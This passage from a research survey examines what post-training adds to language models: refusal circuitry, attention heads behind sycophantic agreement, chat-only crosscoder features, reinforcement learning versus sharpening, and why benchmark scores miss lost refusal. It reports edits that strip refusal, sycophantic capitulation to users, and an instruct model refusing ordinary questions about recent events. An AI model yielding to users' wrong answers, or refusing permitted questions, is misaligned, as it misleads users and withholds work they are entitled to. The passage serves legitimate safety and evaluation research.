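Each layer of these models changes the internal state twice. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. To measure recognition, Weng and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests using each of these changes. To measure refusal, they converted a state h into a score z for every possible next token and compared typical refusal words with typical compliance words:

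R(h) = log Σ exp(z of refusal words) − log Σ exp(z of compliance words)

An MLP's "refusal writing" is R after the MLP makes its change minus R before. Weng and colleagues averaged this over harmful requests, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and summed the differences across layers.

Recognition was already good in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve it. Refusal writing rose in all 18 pairs for the MLPs and in 12 for attention. The MLPs' writing also seemed to move towards the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive writing in base models and 64% in post-trained ones.

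In this comparison, however, the post-trained models had their chat templates and the base models did not. Weng and colleagues therefore gave six pairs exactly the same plain text and measured both models at the same token:

| Model | MLP refusal writing: base | Post-trained | Share in last quarter: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
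| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

Refusal writing still rose in every pair, though only slightly in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 2. The shift towards the last layers appeared in only two of the six pairs, so much of it probably depends on the template.

A patching experiment suggests that the two steps are connected. Weng and colleagues copied attention changes from harmful requests into matching harmless ones, and Gemma 4 12B then refused 58 of 100 harmless requests, up from 14. When they also restored the original MLP changes in some later layers, refusals dropped to 16. Qwen3 8B showed the same pattern, with refusals rising from 11 to 39 and then dropping to 14. In Qwen3.5 9B, the copied attention changes did not change the number of refusals, so the account fits some models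 better than others.

If post-training mainly strengthens the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, a model should still recognize harmful requests after an edit weakens that link. This fits Zhong and Li's conclusion that a model steered into a compliant character still computes a refusal signal.

### Agreeing with the user

Post-trained models also tend to give up a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (September 2026), Chen, Ying and colleagues used patching to separate this behavior from ordinary question answering. They took MMLU science questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly by itself but got wrong after a remark such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They then copied the outputs of single attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention, from the run without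 the remark into the run with it.

Two groups of attention heads could restore the right answer. The group in the later layers retrieves whichever answer the model is about to give. Chen and colleagues identified it by swapping the letters of two options, which changed the correct letter, without stating any opinion. Copying the outputs of these later heads still affected the answer. The group in earlier layers mattered only when the user had stated an opinion.

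The early heads carry the content of the user's opinion, not just the letter of an answer option. Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of hydrogen. Switching off just one of these heads made the model less likely to agree with the user, raising accuracy on the misleading prompts from 0% to as much as 44% while lowering accuracy on the plain questions by at most 6%.

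Chen and colleagues then repeated the patching on the base model:

| Heads | Among the top ten in both models | Correlation of effects | Slope, instruct against base | Average effect of top ten: base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, carrying the opinion | 7 | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Late, retrieving the answer | 9 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.117 | 0.118 |

An effect of 1 would mean that copying one head's output fully restored the original answer. A slope of 1 means that, on average, heads have the same effect in both models. Post-training left answer retrieval almost unchanged but more than doubled the effect of the strongest opinion heads, most of which were already among the strongest in the base model.

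The doubling is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Chen and colleagues chose the ten early heads that were strongest in the instruct model, and some of those will have scored high partly by chance. The slope is less affected by this selection and still shows amplification. The instruct model also kept its chat template while the base model read plain text, so the template may account for some of the difference. The comparison covered only one pair of models.

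The unchanged retrieval heads are one possible explanation for why multiple-choice scores often stay about the same when a model's conduct changes. If these heads work the same way before and after post-training, an edit that targets the opinion heads is unlikely to disturb retrieval.

### Shared features and chat-only features

Sparse autoencoders give a broader view than patching, which tests one task at a time. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each internal state as a sum of a few of them. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

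In *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (2024), Kissane and colleagues tested whether a dictionary learned from a base model could rebuild the chat model's states. In Mistral 7B, they replaced the states at a middle layer with the rebuilt versions and measured how well the chat model predicted web text. The base model's dictionary did almost exactly as well as the chat model's own, though it needed more features per state. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results.

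Dictionaries failed to transfer in two cases. The first was for unusually large states, which make up fewer than 1% of all states and occur mostly at the first token or at line breaks. Extra training on 5 million tokens, compared with the original 800 million, fixed this in Mistral. The second was the first version of Gemma 2B, where transfer failed altogether. Kissane and colleagues point out that post-training had changed this model's weights unusually strongly. A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) Transfer Across Base and Finetuned Language Models?*, likewise found that transfer depends on the model and the kind of fine-tuning.

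Most of these tests used ordinary web text, which gives a chat model little reason to act like an assistant. Averaging over many states can also hide a few features that matter a lot. Kissane and colleagues themselves ask why one model refuses and the other doesn't if their states are so similar.

Crosscoders look for the exceptions. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models at once, with a separate direction for each model:

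h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b_base

h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + b_chat

Here fⱼ is how strongly feature j is active, dⱼ is its direction in each model, and b is a constant. A feature appears to be chat-only if its direction has near-zero length in the base model but not in the chat model.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that many such features are artefacts. The original method penalises every active feature in proportion to the combined length of its two directions. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, dropping its base direction may reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The crosscoder can also split a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature with the same direction, because this doesn't increase the penalty. In Gemma 2 2B, the original method classified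 3,176 features as chat-only, but most were not specific to the chat model.

Training without the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features, about 100 per token on average, largely fixes this. Most of the remaining chat-only features are easy to interpret. Some respond to particular reasons for refusing, such as a request for bomb-making instructions or a remark that stereotypes a nationality. Others respond when a user states something false, asks about the model's own feelings or requests an answer of a certain length. The examples Minder and colleagues describe all concern how to handle a request, rather than new facts about the world.

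They then tested whether these features affect what the chat model writes. They took the base model's states at a middle layer, added the features and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first nine tokens they measured, the half of the features most specific to chat closed about 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while the least specific half closed 6%. The whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap at the start of an answer but only 59% over full answers, so the crosscoder misses a good deal of what post-training does.

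Much of the difference lies in the chat template. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on its markers. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's states only at the markers and the base model's everywhere else, the hybrid matched the chat model at least as closely as one that used the best half of the features. This helps explain why replacing one marker broke refusal in the *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* experiments. Comparisons on plain text, including most of the autoencoder tests, therefore leave out the tokens where the two models differ most.

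A chat-only feature may still come from pretraining. Crosscoders can't distinguish a feature that post-training created from an older one that now responds to different text. For instance, a feature for false claims by users could have begun as one for corrections in forum threads. The dimensions of character that Lu and colleagues found in a base model and Chen and colleagues' opinion heads show that post-training often builds on existing structure. Researchers would have to track a given feature through the intermediate versions of a model such as Olmo 3 to determine whether post-training created it.

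## Abilities that post-training adds

If post-training gave a model new abilities, undoing it removes at least some of them. According to several studies, post-training teaches models to reason better, use recent facts or combine skills in new ways. These claims need checking, because a higher score may instead mean that a model has become better at showing what it could already do.

### More examples, fewer reasoning errors

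If alignment only teaches a format, a model should stop improving after a small number of good examples. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, using tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on 100 examples, then 500, 1,000 and so on until the data ran out. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), coding, following instructions (IFEval) and "multihop" questions, where a model must find one fact to reach another. For example, to name the government post held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, the model first has to identify her as Shirley Temple.

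On every task, the scores roughly followed a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

Here P is the percentage score, D is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve therefore gives a score of about 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500 (the full training set).

Ten times as much data multiplies the score by 10^(1/b). For Llama-3 8B, that factor is 1.35 in mathematics and 1.34 on multihop questions, but only 1.10 in coding. The coding result is fairly close to what the hypothesis predicts, since ten times the data would raise a score of 50 only to 55. The law can hold only over a limited range, because the GSM8K curve would reach 100% at about 280,000 examples and gives 0% for no examples, although the base model already solves some problems.

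To find out what improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the mistakes in wrong answers from Llama-3 models. Format errors mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. The total number of mistakes also tracked reasoning errors more closely than format errors. That correlation is weak evidence, because once a model has learned the format, almost any remaining wrong answer must contain a reasoning or arithmetic error. The continuing fall in mistakes is stronger evidence. The researchers saw a similar trend on GSM1k, a private set of comparable problems, so memorised test questions probably don't explain it.

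Training on style alone improved accuracy much less. Llama-3 8B solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples and 46.5% after training on 1,000 math problems. On multihop questions, the figures were 21% and 36%.

These results refute the idea that a few examples are always enough, but they don't establish that the later examples taught new abilities. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis concerns the length of a program, not how soon scores level off. A few hundred bytes raised Olmo3-32B's GSM8K score by more than 40 points, so a base model's initial score can be far below what it can do. The source of the gain matters less for removal, because a model that loses the effect of the last few thousand examples will solve fewer problems whether those examples taught Llama-3 to reason or made its reasoning more reliable.

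### Facts from after pretraining

Post-training can teach facts. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends, and wrote a direct and a multihop question about each. One direct question asks which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the multihop version asks for the name of that artist's father.

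They compared the base model with a version fine-tuned on older multihop questions. Each model answered without any new information, after training on the events, and with a description of the event in the prompt:

| Model and question | No new facts | Trained on the events | Event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, direct | 8% | 65% | 49% |
| Base, multihop | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned, direct | 32% | 81% | 86% |
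| Fine-tuned, multihop | 27% | 55% | 71% |

The base model's score on direct questions rose from 8% to 65%, so it learned facts after pretraining. But it had trained on those same questions, so the multihop questions are a better test of whether it could use the facts.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that practice with multihop questions helps a model both learn new facts and use them. The table supports only the claim about using facts. The fine-tuned model ended with higher scores, but it started higher, perhaps because it guessed better or because some of the events had reached the pretraining data after all. Training on the events added 57 points to the base model's score on direct questions and 49 to the fine-tuned model's. On multihop questions it added 25 and 28 points, a negligible difference with 100 questions. Putting the event in the prompt, however, added 22 points to the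 base model's multihop score and 44 to the fine-tuned model's.

The official Llama-3 8B Instruct model could not be included because it refused to answer questions about events after its cutoff. Attempts to train away these refusals damaged its other behaviour. The assistant persona therefore obscured anything the model might have learned.

Facts that a model learns in post-training are stored in the update Δ, so scaling Δ back should weaken the model's recall of them along with the persona. This loss would hardly affect MMLU scores, because MMLU's questions cover long-established knowledge. Measuring it would require questions about facts introduced in post-training, such as the contents of the technical manuals that Bhushan and colleagues taught their assistants.

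### What the output layer can supply

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, drew the line between style and ability by where in the network a change takes place. In its last step, a model multiplies its final internal state h by a matrix W, the output layer, to get a score for every possible next token:

scores = W · h

Researchers froze every part of a base model before the output layer, which multiplies the final hidden state h by a weight matrix W to score possible next tokens. They trained only a correction ΔW to that matrix, aiming for (W + ΔW) · h to give nearly the same next-token probabilities as the chat model. This correction can change which words the model prefers in a given state, but not how the model arrives at that state. The researchers call whatever the correction supplies "superficial knowledge".

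These are their results for Llama-2, with URIAL's prompt and LIMA's training examples for comparison. Lower is better for toxicity and harm, and the lowest possible harm score is 1:

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Toxicity | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 | 3.84 |
| 7B base + URIAL | 4.9% | 41% | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 7B base + LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| 7B base + new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
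| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 0.85 | 4.34 |
| 13B base + URIAL | 17.7% | 50% | 0.00 | 1.23 |
| 13B base + LIMA's examples | 11.4% | 51% | 0.91 | 4.61 |
| 13B base + new output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

On toxicity and harm, the new output layer matches the chat model exactly. On GSM8K, it supplies 53% of the chat model's gain at 7 billion weights and 62% at 13 billion. On TruthfulQA, the shares are 94% and 67%. The chat model's predictions differ most from the base model's in the first ten or so tokens of an answer. The new layer reproduces the chat model's predictions almost perfectly there, but less well later in the answer.

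In a problem about a bakery order, the base model added up three prices per dozen and ignored how many dozen the customer had bought. With the new output layer, it laid out the solution as the chat model did and correctly worked out the three costs as $204, $160 and $330. But it gave their sum as $894, while the chat model gave the correct total of $694. Changing which words the model preferred improved its layout, which helped it find the three costs, but didn't enable it to add them correctly.

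Chen and colleagues define "superficial" by where a change acts, not by how many numbers it involves. A superficial change to Llama-2 7B could involve the whole output layer, which contains about 131 million numbers. Morris and colleagues raised a GSM8K score by 15 points with only 13 numbers, but those numbers act on every layer, so Chen and colleagues would not count that change as superficial. An ability can therefore be superficial by their definition and deep by one based on size, or the reverse.

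The experiment shows that a new output layer is enough to produce safe answers from the base model's states, which fits the finding that base models already recognise harmful requests. It doesn't show that refusal is located in the chat model's output layer, and Arditi and colleagues could remove refusal from chat models by editing earlier states. Chen and colleagues also tested the extracted correction as a repair. Attaching it to a model that had lost its safety training restored 88% of the effect of alignment without lowering MMLU accuracy.

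### One attempt or many

RLVR, reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers, greatly raises scores in mathematics and coding. The larger dispute is over whether it gives a model new ways to solve problems or makes it select more reliably among those it already has, an effect known as sharpening.

Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

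pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that a test has two problems. A base model solves each of them 5% of the time. After RLVR, it solves problem A 80% of the time and problem B never:

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@14 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 5% | 5% | 51% | 99% |
| After RLVR | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

Benchmarks ordinarily report pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, and on this measure the trained model scores eight times as high as the base model. With 100 attempts at each problem, however, the base model solves both problems and the trained model solves only one.

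In practice, researchers don't know p. They draw n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate the chance that a random selection of k answers would include one of these:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to models from before and after RLVR in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. The following scores are for Qwen2.5 7B and for the same model after training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem:

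| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 at least once, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes models find correct solutions more efficiently but teaches them no new reasoning, and that it narrows the range of problems they can solve.

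The evidence for narrowing is weaker than the evidence for sharpening. After 150 training steps, the base model led by only 0.8 points at pass@256 on Omni-MATH, and models trained with three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried scored slightly higher than it did. The trained models fall clearly behind only with longer training. MATH500 can reveal little about new abilities, because the base model already solves 96% of it in 256 attempts.

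Lucky guesses could also favour the base model, since one of hundreds of varied attempts may hit the correct number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that the base model rarely solved, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. The pattern was the same in coding, where guessing rarely works because a program must pass several tests.

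By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, outperformed its base model however many attempts each was given. So even on the sceptics' evidence, some post-training adds abilities. Two chat models with the same mathematics score could therefore respond very differently when their post-training is partly removed, depending on whether they learned from their own attempts or from a better model's solutions.

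### Drawing better reasoning from a base model

If RLVR mainly sharpens, sampling a base model's answers differently should give much of the same benefit without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by making likely answers even more likely. They drew answers in proportion to p^α, where p is the base model's probability for a whole answer and α is greater than 1.

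The usual shortcut, sampling at low temperature, sharpens each next-token choice separately and can steer the model away from the most probable answer. Suppose an answer can begin in two ways. The first leads to one solution with probability 0.4, and the second leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the total probability of each beginning, so it favours the second, with (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)² = 0.36 against 0.4² = 0.16. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete answer before adding them up, so it favours the first, with 0.16 against 3 × 0.2² = 0.12.

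Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version, with a preference for text that the base model finds more probable. It never checks whether an answer is right. The results for Qwen2.5 7B, with one final answer per problem, were:

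| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| After GRPO on mathematics | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

On MATH500, low temperature alone recovers just over half of GRPO's gain, and power sampling recovers 86%. Power sampling is better than GRPO at coding, which the GRPO training did not cover, but recovers only about half of GRPO's gain in science. It also generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), one of the papers that have since developed the idea, uses the model's uncertainty to guide the rewriting.

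Newer base models give further support. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) notes that recent base models from Qwen and NVIDIA can solve hard problems without worked examples in the prompt, though correct attempts may be rare. It therefore tests base models on such problems with pass@k. However, base models now often train on written-out reasoning before post-training, as Olmo 3 does, so their abilities may not come from ordinary web text.

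The tiny adapters of Morris and colleagues also fit the sharpening account. Training the same 13 numbers gave a GSM8K score of 91% with reinforcement learning but only 83% with imitation. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation forces a model to store many irrelevant details of the example solutions. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit per attempt. Their GSM8K runs made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes through the data, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes, and everything else in the solutions came from the model.

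The number of parameters that need training depends on the starting model. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 196 parameters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 87% of the improvement it got from training all its weights. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a base model, training the same number of parameters gave 29%. The instruct model's earlier post-training had apparently already taught it some of what it needed.

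Training can produce new skills even when rewards provide little information. Programs that learned Go from wins and losses alone found strategies no person had taught them. Yue and colleagues argue that language models differ because the number of possible texts is vastly larger and most departures from what pretraining taught produce nonsense. A model then earns rewards mainly for solutions it was already fairly likely to write.

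### New combinations of old skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a test that let them control which skills a model had. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct functions with meaningless names, such as func_16, that change a string of letters, for example by reversing or repeating it. The model then had to predict the output without seeing the definitions. If one function reverses a string and another doubles it, applying both to "cat" gives "tactac".

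Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When training included combinations of two functions, accuracy also rose sharply on longer combinations, which the model had never trained on. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems did not have this effect. The skill also carried over to a number puzzle if the model had already learned the puzzle's basic operations.

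The pass@k results explain part of the disagreement with Yue and colleagues. On problems with one or two functions, the gap between the trained and untrained models shrank as the number of attempts grew, as sharpening predicts. With three or more functions, the trained model kept a large lead. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such gains because they tested tasks the base model already did well on.

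*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in controlled experiments. Reinforcement learning improved pass@128 only if pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do, neither too easy nor too hard. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports results that would fit this conclusion. Long training improved a small reasoning model by 54.8% on logic puzzles but by only about 14% in mathematics and coding. Those are average scores, though, so sharpening could also explain them.

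The results of *OMEGA* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical problems, largely agree with those of Yuan and colleagues on combining skills, despite an apparent conflict. Reinforcement learning produced strong results on separate skills, but the models usually failed on problems that needed two of them together. The training for this combination test deliberately left out any problem that needed both skills, and Yuan and colleagues also found that practice on single skills was not enough. In *OMEGA*, accuracy also stayed near zero on problems that called for a new strategy.

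Research from 2026 has not settled the dispute. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, side with Yuan and colleagues. Their evidence comes from an artificial language of rewriting rules, where they knew exactly what kind of data the model had seen in pretraining. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training a model on a planned progression of problems can take it beyond what its base model can do.

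In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) saw no new strategies emerge. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic puzzles in which unfamiliar symbols stood for numbers. In some puzzles, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They fine-tuned one version of the model to work forwards, another to work backwards, and a third to choose between the two at random. All three then solved about 80% of puzzles with two to five steps.

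Krishnamurthy and colleagues next trained the models with reinforcement learning on puzzles with six to nine steps. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%. The model that knew both methods reached at least 95%, mainly because it learned to choose the right method for each puzzle, which they call strategy selection. It also made fewer mistakes within each method, which they call strategy improvement.

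The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new skill. Yuan and colleagues count a longer chain of known functions as one, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues count it as an improvement to an old skill. Both groups used small models and artificial problems. This makes it possible to know what a model had learned beforehand, but hard to say how often current reasoning models learn in either way.

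### What undoing reasoning training should cost

Researchers can test both sides of this dispute by removing the post-training. If reinforcement learning only sharpened abilities the model already had, undoing it should lower scores for a single attempt but leave pass@256 nearly unchanged. Power sampling or a short prompt should then recover much of the loss. If the training taught new combinations of skills, pass@256 should fall on problems that need them, and better sampling should help less. Removing skills learned by imitating a stronger model should have the same effects. In either case, scores on exam questions that mainly require recall should change little.

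Exactly undoing a training stage gives back the model from before it, so the effect of complete removal is easy to measure. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, complete removal would lower Qwen2.5 7B's MATH500 score with one attempt from 76.3% to 34.5% and raise its pass@256 from 95.4% to 96.2%. Some of the 42-point drop would come from badly formatted answers, since the base model had no examples to follow. For Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, undoing the final reinforcement learning stage would lower its reasoning score on MATH by about seven points and raise its persona score, the rating of its chat answers, by ten.

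The effects of partial removal are less predictable. In the closest measurement, Hu and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B with half of its post-training update removed did worse on hard mathematics but better on MMLU-Pro. That matches the expected difference between reasoning and recall, but the update also included fine-tuning and preference training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. VentureBeat reported that gpt-oss-20b-base reasons somewhat less well than the original, but gave no scores. Olmo 3's intermediate versions would allow a cleaner experiment, in which a researcher scales back only the change from reinforcement learning and measures pass@1 and pass@256 at each step.

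Such an experiment matters more now than when researchers ran many of the best-known removal studies. Arditi and colleagues studied models such as Llama-2, Llama-3 and the first Gemma and Qwen models, whose post-training relied mainly on example answers and human preferences. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute recent progress in reasoning and coding largely to reinforcement learning. A stable GSM8K score in one of the older models is therefore weak evidence that a current reasoning model could still do mathematics if it lost much of its post-training.

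## What capability benchmarks can show about alignment

Developers who compress, edit or fine-tune a chat model usually rerun a few standard benchmarks afterwards, but a stable MMLU score does not show that the model still behaves as it did. In the refusal experiments, models that had almost stopped declining harmful requests kept their MMLU scores to within about two points, so one should expect a nearly unchanged score whether or not refusal survived.

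Bayes' rule gives a measure of how little such a score is worth:

odds that refusal survived, given the score = odds beforehand × P(score unchanged | refusal survived) / P(score unchanged | refusal lost)

Suppose an edit is equally likely to have preserved or removed a model's refusal behavior. Suppose also, using invented but plausible figures, that a capability benchmark score stays the same after 98% of the edits that preserve refusal and 95% of the edits that remove it. The likelihood ratio for an unchanged score is then 1.03, so seeing one raises the probability that refusal was preserved from 50% to 51%. Passing a refusal test that 95% of intact models pass, but only 5% of damaged ones, would raise it to 95%.

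Taking a high score as a sign of good conduct is a different mistake, because it compares different models rather than versions of the same model. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models on knowledge and on safety as agents. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B have almost the same score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test (33.3% and 33.2%). On AgentHarm, which gives an agent harmful tasks and deducts marks for each part it completes, Claude scored 0.81 and Mixtral 0.24, where 1 is the safest score.

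Across the whole group, a combined MMLU and GPQA score correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary retail tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40. Its correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) was +0.08 among 21 models and +0.34 among 41. Knowledge weakly predicts conduct, and whether the correlation is positive or negative depends on which conduct one measures.

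### Why exam scores miss a change in conduct

A model doesn't need a persona to answer multiple-choice questions that are scored by the probability it assigns to each option. It doesn't write a response, so it has no chance to refuse, introduce itself or format a list. Few exam questions would prompt a refusal even if it did.

A benchmark's set-up can also remove part of the persona before the test begins. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the company created its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, to test every model in exactly the same way. For a time, chat models therefore ran without their chat templates. When the user winddude raised this in *How is lm-evaluation-harness run for chat and instruct models?*, the staff replied that they ran chat models exactly like the others and called the missing template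 markers "a known limitation of the leaderboard".

The leaderboard's testing software adds the template only when the user sets a flag, according to its guide to chat templates. After Hugging Face made the template an option, another user (Etherll, in *Model benchmarks degraded after re-evaluation*) complained that a model's scores had dropped sharply with the template on. The weights were the same in both runs. A developer who tested the original model without the template and the edited model with it would wrongly blame the edit for any drop the template caused.

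### A hundred changed answers

Average scores don't show changes that cancel out. Suppose the original and edited models answer the same 1,000 questions. The edited model gets 60 questions wrong that the original got right, and 40 right that the original got wrong. Accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, although correctness changed on 100 questions.

Let b be the number of right answers that turned wrong, c the number of wrong answers that turned right, and n the number of questions. Then

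change in accuracy = (c − b) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The change in accuracy is −2.0 points with a standard error of 1.0 points, so the 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from −3.96 to −0.04. This interval barely excludes zero, and an exact test on the 60 to 40 split of switched answers gives p = 0.057, which many researchers would report as no significant difference. If the split had been 50 to 50, the same number of answers would have switched, but accuracy would not have changed.

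This calculation is "paired" because it uses both models' results on each question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing over comparing two averages. If the original had scored 70% and the edited model 68%, an unpaired comparison would give an interval of about ±4 points, twice as wide as the paired one. Averaging several answers to each question narrows the paired interval further. On a test with 164 questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 4 points, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing and averaging together can reduce the error of a comparison to 1 or 2 points.

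Small differences in score are often noise, even on a large test. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. A model that samples its tokens can also give different answers each time it is run. If two runs of the original model disagree on 80 questions, 100 changed answers after an edit are only slight evidence that the edit had any effect.

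A compressed model can keep nearly the same benchmark accuracy even when many of its answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) studied quantization, which stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Across six methods and seven tests, average accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. When the researchers removed the last layers from Llama-2 13B, its MMLU accuracy held up, but the number of switched answers rose almost in line with the number of layers removed.

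Gains nearly match losses, even though a right answer can change to any of three wrong options and a wrong answer can become right in only one way. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between the model's top two options. In Llama-2 70B, that gap was 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers changed more easily. In one 4-bit version, 5.0% of right answers and 13.2% of wrong ones changed.

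If the original model gets 630 of 1,000 questions right, then at those rates about 32 right answers become wrong and about 49 wrong answers change to a different option. By chance, a third of those 49 would become correct, for a net loss of 1.6 points. The true loss should be smaller, because a model's second choice is right more often than a random option.

The switched answers matter for users. On MT-Bench, which tests written conversation, compressed models with many switches did significantly worse than the originals. Dutta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how much a modified model differs from the original, as well as its accuracy. But counting switches can still miss a change. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) compressed models that answer questions about images. Only 265 of 9,000 answers switched, but the models' scores for yes and no still shifted.

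A developer can treat a count of switched answers as a warning that the model has changed, but not as a measure of its alignment. A compressed model could switch many answers and still refuse as reliably as before, while an edit that switches very few could remove every refusal.

### Safety tests that follow capability

Many safety benchmarks track general ability, so they may not measure alignment separately from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU and GSM8K. They put every test on the same scale and found the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. They used this sum, which captured 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and correlated the two rankings.

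In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models look safer:

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises moral considerations | 82% |
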